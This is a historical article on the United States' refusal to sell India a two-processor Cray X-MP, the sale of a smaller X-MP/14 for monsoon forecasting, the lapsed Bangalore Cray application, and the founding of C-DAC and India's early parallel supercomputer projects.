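# India's PARAM supercomputer and the United States' refusal to export Cray machines

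## What was a supercomputer in the 1980s, and why did governments control its sale?

PARAM is a family of supercomputers that the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), an Indian government body in Pune, has built since the late 1980s. Before C-DAC existed, India had tried to buy a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer from Cray Research of Minnesota, but the US government considered it too advanced to export to India. In October 1987, the two governments signed agreements for the sale of a less sophisticated system, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* dates the delivery of C-DAC's first full machine, the PARAM 8000, to August 1991. Whether the American refusal hindered or helped India is still disputed.

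A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its day for numerical work. The Cray-1A that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) installed in England in 1978 was the fastest of its time. *Supercomputing at ECMWF* (Hawkins and Weger, 2015) puts its power at about a tenth of a modern smartphone's. Manufacturers built such machines in small numbers and charged tens of millions of dollars for them, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study of American export controls. In August 1985 American officials counted 109 US-made supercomputers worldwide outside the Defense Department. Sixty-five were in the United States, only six of them at universities, according to the papers of the U.S. Department of State's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985).

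### Vector and parallel computers

A weather forecasting program lays a grid over the map and stores temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at every point. It uses the laws of physics to work out what each value will be a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the last day of the forecast.

Take a toy version with eight rows and eight columns, 64 points in all, and a single temperature at each. At every time step each temperature moves a little toward those of its four neighbours:

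new T = T + k × (N + S + E + W − 4 × T)

Here T is the point's temperature, N, S, E and W are the temperatures to its north, south, east and west, and k is a small constant. The rule takes seven operations: four additions, one subtraction and two multiplications. The whole grid therefore needs 448 operations per time step, not counting the special treatment of its outer edge.

An ordinary processor of the period took these one at a time, with one instruction for each operation. A vector computer, such as the Cray, has instructions that apply one operation to a whole list of numbers. The program puts the 64 northern neighbours in one list and the 64 southern neighbours in another, and a single instruction adds the two lists. Seven instructions cover the grid instead of 448. The processor's circuits work on the 64 pairs in overlapping stages, like an assembly line, and once the line is full,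 they finish one sum every clock tick.

A parallel computer divides the grid among many cheaper processors. Suppose it has four nodes, each a processor with its own memory, and each node takes a block of four rows by four columns. Each node then has 112 operations to do, a quarter of the work, and all four run at the same time. But a point on the inner edge of a block has a neighbour whose temperature is stored in another node's memory, so before every time step each node must receive eight temperatures, four from each of the two blocks beside it, and send eight. With 16 nodes, a node in the middle of the grid has only 28 operations to do but still needs eight temperatures from its neighbours. If the links between nodes are slow, then as more nodes are added, they soon spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

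ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting* describes the same problem in full-scale forecasting. Weather in one place affects the weather around it, so the processors need a very fast way to exchange results. Forecasters also had to rewrite their programs. ECMWF received its first massively parallel machine only in 1994, and the change took substantial work on the forecasting system. Seymour Cray, the founder of Cray Research, reputedly compared the choice between a few powerful processors and many weak ones to ploughing a field with "two strong oxen or 1024 chickens". Machines built from many cheap microprocessors later prevailed, but in 1987 a weather service that wanted a proven tool bought a vector machine.

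Engineers measure speed on this kind of work in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A floating-point operation is an addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that can have a fractional part and range from very small to very large. One MFLOPS is a million such operations a second, and one GFLOPS is a billion. A machine's peak speed is the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy, while its sustained speed is the rate it reaches on a real program.

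ECMWF's Cray-1A ran its operational weather model at between a quarter and a third of its peak speed. Its clock ran at 80 million cycles a second and its processor could deliver two results per cycle, for a peak of 160 million floating-point operations per second (MFLOPS). Hawkins and Weger report that it sustained 50 MFLOPS on the model, while Dent's *Use of the Fujitsu VPP700 for Weather Forecasting at ECMWF* (1997) gives about 40.

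The toy grid shows one cause. The Cray had separate circuits for addition and multiplication, and it produced two results per tick only when both were busy. The rule above needs five additions and subtractions but only two multiplications, so the multiplying circuit is idle for three of the adding circuit's five passes through the list. That gives seven results every five ticks, or 1.4 per tick, which is 112 MFLOPS before counting any memory delays.

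### Dual use

A program that calculates pressure and temperature across a grid of air is similar to programs that calculate them inside an exploding bomb or around a missile's nose. Export officials call goods with both civil and military applications dual-use, and a supercomputer is a clear example because the buyer can change its purpose by loading another program. William Schneider, the under secretary of state who ran the American discussions in 1985, listed nuclear weapons design and testing, anti-submarine warfare and the planned missile shield of the Strategic Defense Initiative among the uses that worried the government. The government was also worried about code-breaking. When India's request became public, The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (December 1986) described the machine as able to predict the weather or design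 nuclear weapons.

Such lists make a supercomputer's value to a bomb programme look more obvious than it is. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for the US Congress, point out that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. Advanced computers matter more for later generations of smaller and more efficient weapons. Simulating an explosion also depends on data from real ones, so a fast computer adds little for a country without test results. A country that has them can use the computer to get by with fewer tests and to hide its progress.

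### The controls

The United States and its allies had coordinated their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc since 1949 through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The committee met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods and could stop an export from any member state. Each government issued its own export licences. An American firm applied to the Commerce Department for permission to sell a controlled product to a named buyer abroad.

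CoCom's rules restricted exports to communist countries, but a Soviet scientist might still use a Western supercomputer in a third country, or even in America. According to Schneider's memorandum, scientists from the restricted countries had already had hundreds of hours on such machines in the United States. Once Japanese firms began to build supercomputers in the early 1980s, a buyer refused by the United States could also turn to Japan. In March 1984 a committee of senior US officials decided to seek an agreement with Japan, then the only other manufacturer. Later that year the two governments agreed to make every foreign sale conditional on denying access to citizens of the countries on CoCom's blacklist. In 1985 the State Department still treated the existence of the arrangement as classified.

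The agreement extended control to buyers outside the communist world, including India. It worked informally. For its first seven years, the two governments coordinated sales of about ten of the fastest models, which they listed by name, and the Commerce Department settled the terms of each American sale with the manufacturer. Those terms included safeguards, which are conditions on who may use the machine and for what. Goodman and colleagues cite round-the-clock surveillance, software that records the computer's activity, and limits on staff access. Because the governments published no rules, American manufacturers came to regard the decisions as arbitrary. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), they also complained that Japan enforced the guidelines less strictly, which let Japanese firms sell where American firms could not.

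Supercomputers were easier to control than most electronics. Johnston explains that they were hard to buy and use secretly because they were large and few, and a buyer needed the maker's help for years to keep one running. Personal computers had none of these features, and the Commerce Department freed the first wave of them for export in January 1985. Goodman and colleagues found few examples of covert acquisition of Western supercomputers during the Cold War and judged the policy highly effective. They could count only the cases that came to light, and the Commerce Department paid for their study.

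American manufacturers pressed for a published definition, and in 1988 Congress required one. The line then moved repeatedly, as the account by Goodman and colleagues shows:

| Date | Where the line lay |
|---|---|
| 1984 | About ten named models, plus any new one above 100 MFLOPS |
| December 1988 | 160 MFLOPS, the peak speed of the Cray-1 (proposal) |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 or 300 MFLOPS, depending mainly on the destination (proposal) |
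| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. CoCom adopted the measure in 1990 so that one formula could rate every computer from a desktop machine upward. An MTOPS is roughly an MFLOPS, but the formula also counts operations on whole numbers and adjusts for the length of the numbers a machine handles. Officials could calculate the rating from a machine's design without running a program. It therefore measured peak speed and ignored memory and the time that processors spend waiting for each other. The US Commerce Department used it from August 1991 until April 2006. By then, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), experts agreed that it greatly overrated groups of ordinary processors compared with true vector machines. The replacement formula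 counted 90 per cent of a vector processor's peak speed and only 30 per cent of any other processor's.

### India's position

India was not part of the Soviet bloc, so CoCom's embargo did not determine whether it could buy a supercomputer. American officials were still wary of selling it one, for three reasons.

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Treaty members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection, so Washington had no such pledge from India to rely on. India's one test had given it some of the experimental data that make simulation useful, though not much. The White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1991), gave countries that had not signed the treaty as an example of buyers who would face strict safeguards when he described the renewed agreement with Japan in June 1991.

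The Soviet Union was India's main arms supplier, and officials in Washington feared that supercomputer technology would leak to Moscow whatever India promised. Some also expected India to use the machine for defence, possibly against Pakistan, America's main ally in South Asia. However, President Reagan had promised in 1985 to sell India high technology, and the State Department wanted better relations with India. Indian observers expected the Pentagon to resist. No non-Western country had yet bought an American computer of this class, so the negotiators had no precedent to follow.

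India's own computers were far slower than a Cray. Patnaik, a computer scientist in Bangalore, lists what the country had when C-DAC began in 1988:

- mainframes from IBM (the 3090), DEC, Control Data (the Cyber 730 and 830), ICL and NEC
- large minicomputers from Norsk Data of Norway
- smaller machines such as the HP 1000, the PDP-11 and the MicroVAX.

Patnaik puts the peak speed of these machines below 10 MFLOPS. This is a rounded upper limit for the whole group, not a measurement of each model, but even a large error would leave them well short of the 160 MFLOPS that the Cray-1 had offered since 1976.

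The weather service was worse off. According to AIDMI, an Indian institute for disaster mitigation, the India Meteorological Department ran an IBM 360/44 from 1973 until 1989. Chinmaya IAS's *Forecasts with aid of computer*, a news item from the day of the purchase agreement, gives the machine's speed as about a million calculations a second. The computer could run a model that treats the atmosphere as a single layer and predicts the movement of monsoon depressions one or two days ahead.

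Farmers and flood authorities wanted longer warning of the monsoon. Forecasts beyond a few days need a model of the whole globe, because next week's weather over India starts somewhere else. They also need the atmosphere divided into many layers; ECMWF's early model had 15. Adding detail greatly increases the computation. Halving the distance between grid points quadruples their number and requires time steps half as long, which makes eight times the work.

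ECMWF's ten-day forecast gives a rough idea of the gap. Its Cray ran at 50 MFLOPS for five hours, performing about 900 billion operations. A computer with a peak of 10 MFLOPS, the top of Patnaik's range, would need about 80 hours for the same job if it sustained the same share of its peak. The Christian Science Monitor put the time on less powerful machines at more than 150 hours. The meteorologists' IBM, at a million operations a second, would have taken over ten days, longer than the period being forecast.

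## What did the United States refuse India, and what did it sell?

The United States refused to sell India a Cray X-MP/24 but sold it a smaller, one-processor X-MP/14, which went into service for monsoon forecasting in 1989. Short accounts of the refusal commonly omit this sale. Cray then built another machine, No. 1205, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the United States let the sale drag on until India withdrew, and Cray never shipped it.

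### The deadlock of 1985 and 1986

On 27 March 1987, Reuters reported that India had been trying for more than two years to buy an advanced supercomputer, preferably a two-processor Cray X-MP. Indian scientists wanted to use it to model the monsoon and issue forecasts four to ten days ahead. According to The Christian Science Monitor, India wanted at least two machines and was also considering models from Control Data, another American manufacturer. Some American officials were more willing to sell older technology. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, said India would not pull out what the Americans were throwing into "the garbage pit".

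The two governments spent about a year arguing over safeguards. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspect it without warning, and India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. In December 1986 the negotiators reached a tentative agreement in New Delhi. Its details were secret, but observers in Delhi believed that the United States had dropped both demands. Sources close to the talks told Reuters that each side had conceded more than its instructions allowed and had gone home to consult.

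Neither side could be sure that Washington would accept the result. Most of the opposition there came from defence officials. Indian officials also worried that the new scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran would delay a decision. John Gunther Dean, the American ambassador in New Delhi from 1985 to 1988, described the problem in general terms years later. He recalled in *Oral History Interview* that departments would pursue directly opposed policies towards India, and that Washington sometimes acted on major issues without telling him.

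These opponents feared a leak to Moscow, which could have happened without the machine leaving India. In *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990), Gary Milhollin, a law professor who campaigned against such exports, wrote that thousands of Soviet personnel worked in Indian industry and science, and that they could use an Indian supercomputer to break codes if they gained access to it. The Christian Science Monitor described a less direct route. A supercomputer can be used to write software that speeds up slower computers, and someone who studied that software might learn how the supercomputer worked.

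During the deadlock, India also showed interest in a Japanese supercomputer. In November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing for the sale, but by the end of December Washington was complaining that the Japanese were not following them. The Japanese option put some pressure on the Americans. However, Japan attached conditions to its own sales under the 1984 agreement, so India could not expect to avoid safeguards by buying there.

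### From two processors to one

On 25 March 1987, Dean handed Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi a letter from President Reagan, which the National Security Archive (1987) holds in declassified form. Reagan wrote that his administration had reviewed the safeguards initialled in New Delhi and found them a satisfactory basis for exporting "a supercomputer", without naming a model. He also reported progress on an early launch for an Indian satellite and on American help with India's Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter then in development. He asked Gandhi in turn to urge Soviet leaders to withdraw from Afghanistan, but did not make the computer conditional on it.

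Two days later The New York Times reported that the United States would let India buy a somewhat less powerful computer than it had sought. An Indian official told Reuters that, if this was true, the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns". The American embassy called the machine powerful and relevant to India's needs, but would not say whether it was less powerful than the one India had requested.

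By the end of March, Washington had accepted the safeguards, but which computer India would get was still undecided. The Indian official promised an announcement within two weeks, but it took 28 weeks. The Los Angeles Times reported that India ended the stalemate by settling for the smaller Cray, days before Gandhi was due in Washington. On 9 October 1987, Dean and the Indian foreign secretary signed two agreements, one for the sale and one setting guidelines for future exports of American computers to India. The newspaper reported a price of $20 million. Until then, Cray had sold this model, the X-MP/14, only to America's Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company.

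In Cray's model numbers, the first digit gave the number of processors and the rest gave the memory in millions of words, each word holding one number. The X-MP/24 had two processors and four million words. The X-MP/14 had the same memory but only one processor, so the United States had withheld half the X-MP/24's arithmetic power.

In November, Krishna Kaul, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, asked why the government was buying a supercomputer of inferior quality. The Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987) records the reply that K. Natwar Singh, the minister of state for external affairs, gave on 12 November. He said that the American government had agreed to release the X-MP/14 "or equivalent models", but that the X-MP/24 was "not considered releasable". He added that the two models used exactly the same technology and identical processors,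 and that the X-MP/14 had a lower capacity but met India's needs.

Singh had an interest in defending the purchase, but he was right about the hardware. Losing a processor also mattered less for weather forecasting than the word "inferior" suggests. A program that kept both processors busy would take at most twice as long on one. Even if a ten-day forecast took ten hours on the smaller Cray instead of five hours, forecasters would have the result the same day.

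Singh's assurance that the machine met India's needs is harder to reconcile with Gandhi's letter to Reagan a month earlier. In that letter of October 1987, also held by the National Security Archive (1987), Gandhi accepted the computer and hoped that it would "be upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements". Reagan (1987) announced in *Remarks Following Discussions With Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India* that the two leaders, who met on 20 October, had agreed to consult regularly so that American supercomputer exports to India would keep pace with scientific advances while protecting American technology. The weather centre's own history dates the next upgrade to 2001.

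Dean believed that the White House had made the sale possible. He credited Robert Dean, an unrelated White House staff member who handled high technology, with obtaining top-level clearance, and he called the sale an exception to American practice at the time. The ambassador had signed the agreement himself and had reason to be proud of it, but his account is consistent with press reports of opposition from defence officials and with Gandhi's thanks to Reagan for his "personal interest and initiative".

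### The Cray at the weather centre

The computer went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in New Delhi. According to NCMRWF, India chose the X-MP/14 in 1988 and dedicated the machine to the nation on 25 March 1989. The choice came after the October 1987 agreement, probably because it settled only what the United States would release. India still had to select a configuration and order it from Cray.

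Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, wrote that the United States sold the machine under strict conditions, kept it under direct American security until 1994 and blocked its use for space and nuclear research. When the United States later discussed a computer for Bangalore, it proposed that Cray representatives "also" be placed there, according to Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, a trade newsletter item that Shivram Halan posted online. The word "also" suggests that Cray staff had helped monitor the earlier machine.

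Direct American security sounds stricter than the compromise that observers described in December 1986. Both descriptions could be true if Americans guarded the machine and checked its records while Indian staff ran it. The observers may instead have been wrong about the secret terms, or the governments may have tightened them before signing.

The centre's narrow purpose made the restrictions easier to enforce. Milhollin opposed further sales to India but accepted that inspectors could check this one. He called the computer a "single-user, single-use" machine because the weather service ran one program on it, with one kind of data. An auditor who knew how that program normally behaved could spot any other job in the computer's records. A missile designer would have had to hide both a separate program and its data among the forecasts.

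The restrictions appear to have worked against at least one group of outsiders. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), published in the Washington Post that March, described Indian press reports from the previous May about aeronautical engineers who had tried to use the weather Cray for "urgent calculations" on the Light Combat Aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. According to The Times of India, the centre turned them away. The Indian press presented the episode as "American highhandedness", while Cray officials cited it as evidence that the safeguards worked. Cray had an interest in this reading because it wanted permission to sell another machine, but its officials and the Indian press agreed that the engineers did not get in, despite having opposite complaints.

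The Light Combat Aircraft was the same project that Reagan had offered to support. In a letter of March 1987, he told Gandhi that the Pentagon had finished an exhaustive review of the technologies it could release for the fighter. American firms could therefore help build the plane, but its Indian designers could not use the Cray already in Delhi, because the safeguards restricted it to weather forecasting. This limit mattered far more to Indian engineers than the missing processor, because the same conditions would also have barred them from using an X-MP/24.

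### Cray No. 1205

Indian universities soon wanted supercomputers of their own. In November 1989 the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Administration Contemplating Not Selling Supercomputer to Israel* reported that an Indian Institute of Technology was seeking a Cray. It quoted a State Department spokesman as saying that officials scrutinised every such application from countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By April 1990 a second Indian application was pending, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Milhollin attacked both proposed sales, along with others to Brazil and Israel, in The Washington Post (1990).

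Cray built the Bangalore machine before it had permission to export it. Auerbach wrote in March 1993 that the company had made the computer, No. 1205 in the late-model X-MP EA series, three years earlier and that it cost $10 million. According to the *Cray chips newsletter*, which circulated among the company's factory staff, No. 1202 in the same series went to the Savannah River Plant, a US Department of Energy nuclear site, for reactor safety studies and other research. No. 1206 left for the Naval Weapons Center in California in March 1989. If Cray built the series in numerical order, the Indian machine may have been a year older than Auerbach thought, but the company could have reserved the number and built the computer later.

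Two press reports together imply that No. 1205 had a speed of about 214 MFLOPS. Auerbach wrote that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and Halan gives that PARAM's reported peak speed as 6 GFLOPS. The Bangalore computer was therefore faster than the Cray-1, which ran at 160 MFLOPS, but was no longer among the fastest machines in the world.

American critics objected more to who would use the Bangalore Cray than to its speed. The weather Cray ran one program, but the Bangalore machine would be open to a whole faculty working on many subjects. Milhollin wrote that the institute's researchers studied stresses on rocket bodies and supersonic combustion, and that India had used a rocket stage from its civilian space programme in its first intermediate-range missile. He argued that inspection could not solve this problem. An inspector can see that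 a professor calculated the flow of air around a fin, but not whether the fin belongs to an aircraft or a missile. The records would show who had used the machine and for how long, but little about why.

Milhollin also argued that the sale would break the Commerce Department's own rules. These set five tests for a buyer's country:

- membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- international inspection of all its nuclear activities
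- a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States
- public support for non-proliferation
- general cooperation on the subject.

In his view, India failed all five. He also overstated a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, writing that the two countries had agreed not to sell supercomputers to developing countries that rejected the treaty. In 1986 the two governments set rules for competing over the sale to India, which they would not have needed if both had promised not to sell, and in 1987 the United States sold India the X-MP/14.

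The US government was divided again, but along different lines. In April 1990, by Milhollin's account, the Commerce and State departments wanted to approve the sales, and the Pentagon had joined them after vetoing every such export under Reagan. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed the sales, with help from the Department of Energy. In his article the following winter, Milhollin listed the Pentagon among the opponents. Either the Pentagon had changed its position again or he had misjudged it in April.

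In 1986 American officials worried mainly that the Soviet Union would gain access to the Cray. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, a year before India gave up on No. 1205, but this did not lead to the machine's release. Johnston describes how official concern moved from the Eastern bloc to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons elsewhere. In 1990 President Bush's administration had started a programme that required exporters to apply for a licence whenever the Commerce Department warned them that a buyer might use a product to develop such weapons. This made India's own nuclear and missile work the central issue in the dispute.

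The two governments argued for about two years over how to prevent the Bangalore computer from being used for weapons work. The United States proposed stationing Cray representatives at the institute, and India refused. Cray considered the planned safeguards sufficient. A Commerce Department official had told JTA in 1989 that the government had 297 days to rule on an export licence. By December 1992 the Bangalore application had been pending for more than 950 days, and India then withdrew.

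Cray could not find another buyer because customers could get newer machines for the same money. No. 1205 stayed at the Wisconsin factory with its outer panels removed, and engineers used it to test spare parts. The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998) cites US officials who said that Digital Equipment Corporation shipped an American supercomputer to the institute in 1996.

### Why the Bangalore sale failed

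Ahmed and Mazumdar gave a different explanation in *Us Security Clampdown A Virus For Computer Majors*, published in the Indian newspaper Business Standard in February 1998. They wrote that the United States forced Cray to abandon the sale by setting a ceiling of 900 MTOPS in 1991, then lifted the limit in 1993, once computers of that speed were on general sale. In Auerbach's account, India gave up the purchase because the governments could not agree on safeguards.

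From June 1991, the official limit was 195 MTOPS. Under the rules that Fitzwater announced, India could still buy a computer above it, subject to strict safeguards and prior consultation between the United States and Japan, though the U.S. government might deny some applications. In autumn 1993, according to Johnston, the Clinton administration decided to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS.

A limit of 900 MTOPS would probably not have stopped No. 1205. The machine's peak speed was about 214 MFLOPS, and its MTOPS rating would have been somewhat higher, but that rating would have had to be more than four times the MFLOPS figure to reach 900. But the machine was above the 195 threshold, so India could buy it only with safeguards, and the two governments were arguing about that condition.

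The timing also supports Auerbach. Milhollin was campaigning against the Bangalore application in April 1990, so a rule made in 1991 cannot have started the dispute. The talks lasted until December 1992, a year and a half after the new definition, and there would have been little to discuss if a fixed ceiling had ruled out the machine. Auerbach also spoke to Cray and wrote within three months of the withdrawal, while Ahmed and Mazumdar mentioned the affair in passing more than five years later. They may have been thinking of the real rule changes of 1991 and 1993 and given the wrong number for them.

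Two of the people Auerbach quoted, from Cray and from the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted looser controls and had reason to put all the blame on the licensing system. He quoted no Indian official on why India withdrew when it did. Impatience was probably part of the reason, but India also had less need to keep waiting, because the X-MP design was ten years old by then and India had its own PARAM machines from C-DAC.

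### Dates and models in later accounts

Some Indian articles of the 1990s got the history of the weather Cray wrong. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) dated the purchase to about 15 years earlier, or about 1979, before Cray had released the X-MP. Auerbach described the X-MP's technology as 11 years old in 1993, which dates it to about 1982. Down To Earth also placed the computer at the headquarters of the India Meteorological Department, while NCMRWF's history places it at NCMRWF.

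Martin and Raghuram began their October 1996 article by saying that the United States had denied India the Cray seven years earlier, which would be 1989. India inaugurated its X-MP/14 that same year, and they knew of the sale, because they describe the machine later in the article. They may have meant the university applications, which were under review in 1989, but their first sentence alone implies that India never got a Cray.

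Accounts also exaggerated the American downgrade. The Reuters dispatch of March 1987 described the computer offered to India both as "generations inferior" to the one it wanted and as somewhat less powerful. The second description was correct, since both models used the same processor.

Prices help identify which machine a writer means. In December 1986 the Christian Science Monitor reported a price of $15 million for the computer under negotiation, before the governments had settled on a model. The $20 million figure from October 1987 was for the X-MP/14, and the $10 million figure in articles from 1993 was for No. 1205.

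| Machine | Intended user | Request | American response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP/24 (two processors) | Monsoon forecasters | India was seeking a supercomputer by early 1985 and preferred this type | Offered a smaller model in March 1987; "not considered releasable" in November 1987 | Refused |
| Cray X-MP/14 (one processor) | NCMRWF, New Delhi | India accepted it in place of the X-MP/24 | Agreement signed 9 October 1987 | Delivered; dedicated 25 March 1989 |
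| Cray, model not known | An Indian Institute of Technology | By November 1989 | Under review in 1990 | Unclear |
| Cray X-MP EA, No. 1205 | Indian Institute of Science, Bangalore | By April 1990 | No agreement on safeguards | Lapsed; India withdrew in December 1992 |

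## Why was C-DAC founded, and was it a response to the refusal?

C-DAC grew partly out of the dispute over the Cray, but India founded it after the United States had agreed to sell the X-MP/14 for weather forecasting. Indian laboratories had begun work on parallel computers even earlier. The long delay and the restrictions on the X-MP/14 explain the decision to found C-DAC better than the refusal to sell the X-MP/24 does.

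### Three founding dates

Accounts of C-DAC's founding give November 1987, March 1988 or August 1988. Each date marks a different step.

The government had probably announced its plan for the centre by 19 November 1987, because two members of the Rajya Sabha referred to an answer it gave that day when they asked in February 1988 what an "Advanced Computer Research Centre" in Pune would cost. The Rajya Sabha's *Development of advanced computer system* (1988) records the reply that K. R. Narayanan, the minister of state for science and technology, gave on 25 February. He called the centre the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing Technology, or C-DACT. It already had a project office in Pune and a coordination office in the Department of Electronics in New Delhi, and it would become an autonomous institution "shortly". Narayanan put the cost at Rs 37 crore (Rs 370 million) over three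 years and said that the government was not consulting any foreign company.

C-DAC dates from March 1988 and celebrates 17 March as its foundation day. Its first director, Vijay Bhatkar, said in *Dr. Vijay Bhatkar*, an interview on the website CrazyEngineers, that the centre was launched on Gudi Padwa, the Marathi new year, which fell that month.

Patnaik dates the start of C-DAC's First Mission, a three-year programme with its own budget, to August 1988. Bhatkar recalled that bureaucratic hurdles had kept him from recruiting anyone, even a secretary, for six months, which may explain why Patnaik describes C-DAC as starting almost from scratch in August. Patnaik also writes that the finished machine arrived in August 1991 without any delay. That is correct if the three years are counted from August 1988, but if they are counted from March 1988, the machine was five months late.

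| Date | The Cray | Indian parallel computers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | Negotiators reach a tentative agreement on safeguards | Flosolver runs in Bangalore |
| March 1987 | The United States offers a smaller machine | A defence official proposes what became PACE |
| October 1987 | The two governments sign the agreement for the X-MP/14 | – |
| November 1987 | An Indian minister says the X-MP/24 is "not considered releasable" | The plan for a centre in Pune is probably public |
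| February 1988 | – | C-DOT signs the contract for CHIPPS; C-DACT has a project office |
| March 1988 | – | C-DAC opens as an institution |
| August 1988 | – | C-DAC's First Mission begins; PACE receives its funds |
| March 1989 | India inaugurates the X-MP/14 | – |

All three founding dates fall after the agreement of 9 October 1987, but the date of the decision to create C-DAC is less certain. Patnaik puts it in 1987 without naming a month. In 1998 Business Standard reported that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had asked the Department of Electronics in 1986-87 to start a parallel processing project. In Indian official usage, 1986-87 normally means the financial year that ended on 31 March 1987. If the newspaper used it that way, Gandhi acted while the two governments were still arguing over safeguards, or at the latest in the week when the United States offered the smaller machine. By then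 India had waited about two years, but the United States had not clearly refused it anything.

### Delay, conditions or refusal?

Patnaik, writing in the mid-1990s, attributes the programme to the delay in getting a Cray X-MP for weather forecasting and to "a firm belief" that India had the skilled scientists and engineers to develop the technology itself. He does not mention a refusal. Narayanan's answer of February 1988 gives no motive, but he had not been asked for one.

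Later accounts are more dramatic. In the presentation *Supercomputing in India*, Kuvelkar (2019), a senior director of C-DAC, wrote that India planned to buy a supercomputer, the United States denied the sale, and the government then set up C-DAC. Kuvelkar left out the X-MP/14, although India had agreed to buy it five months before C-DAC opened.

Outlook India's 1998 article *100,000,000,000 Barks And Bytes* mentions the X-MP/14 and links C-DAC to the refusal of a second Cray. This order of events conflicts with the known applications, because the first for a university Cray dates from 1989, more than a year after C-DAC began work. Gandhi left office that December and died in May 1991, so the collapse of the Bangalore sale in 1992 could not have led him to found C-DAC. India had wanted at least two machines from the start, and Bhatkar recalled that the Indian Institute of Science was hoping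 for one by 1985. American officials may have informally discouraged a second purchase before 1988, but the article gives no details of such a refusal.

Sam Pitroda, an engineer who advised Gandhi on technology, recalls in *Vignettes of working with Rajiv Gandhi* that he was with the prime minister when President Reagan called. By Pitroda's account, Reagan said the United States was denying approval for the Cray because it feared India would use the technology to develop a nuclear weapon. Pitroda says he then told Gandhi that India could build its own supercomputer.

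The call is hard to date. If Reagan refused by telephone before his letter of March 1987, which cleared the way for a sale, the refusal did not last. If he called later, he must have meant the X-MP/24 or another machine, since the sale of the X-MP/14 went ahead. Pitroda may have merged two disputes, because the reason he gives fits the Bangalore dispute better than the earlier one, in which American officials worried mainly about a leak to Moscow.

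Bhatkar's account is closer to the record. He told Katdare that the United States agreed to sell after long negotiations, but with "humiliating conditions" on the computer's use, and that Gandhi then called on Indian scientists to build one. This explains why India would start a national programme with a Cray already on the way, since the weather Cray did not help the other Indian scientists and engineers who needed a supercomputer.

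### Flosolver, PACE and CHIPPS

C-DAC was one of several Indian projects to build a parallel computer. Of the three described below, only one clearly fits the explanation that the Cray dispute caused the whole effort. If it had, we would expect the projects to have started after the dispute became serious and their founders to have mentioned it.

The first was Flosolver, which the National Aerospace Laboratories (NAL) in Bangalore started in 1986 and had running that December. It had four Intel 8086 processors, each with an 8087 chip to speed up arithmetic, the same types that personal computers used. Patnaik explains that NAL's UNIVAC computer could not handle the laboratory's air-flow calculations, and that similar projects abroad influenced the designers. He does not connect Flosolver with the Cray. American reluctance to sell large computers may have been one reason NAL was still using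 the UNIVAC, but NAL's need for a more powerful computer did not depend on the weather service's negotiations.

The government did not at first support Flosolver on the scale that NAL wanted. Roddam Narasimha, a former director of NAL, said that Flosolver was to have been India's first parallel supercomputer, but that NAL could not get funds for it earlier. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), which quotes him, also reports that NAL had brought out Flosolver that April. This must refer to a later and larger version.

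The link to the Cray is explicit for PACE, the Processor for Aerodynamic Computations and Evaluation. In March 1987 the physicist G. Venkataraman, then at the Department of Atomic Energy, visited V. S. Arunachalam, the scientific adviser to India's defence minister. Venkataraman (1996) recalled in *Parallel Computers* that Arunachalam said the Light Combat Aircraft programme needed a supercomputer and added, "As you know the CRAY is not available to us." Arunachalam proposed that Venkataraman move to the Defence Research and Development Organisation and build a parallel computer instead.

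Venkataraman reconstructed the words nine years later, but he took part in the conversation and the statement fits the circumstances. Arunachalam may have spoken before Reagan's approval reached Gandhi late that month. Even if Arunachalam knew of the approval, the safeguards would still keep aircraft designers off the machine.

Venkataraman and a colleague, Neelakantan, had moved to Hyderabad by December 1987. Their laboratory, the Advanced Numerical Research and Analysis Group (ANURAG), formally opened in May 1988 with a staff of barely a dozen. Its PACE project, which aimed to build a machine with 128 processors, received its funds around August. They considered using the transputer, a British microprocessor with built-in links to neighbouring processors, which many people then thought was the best choice for parallel computers. But they chose a Motorola chip because their industrial partner,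 the state-owned Electronics Corporation of India, already knew it.

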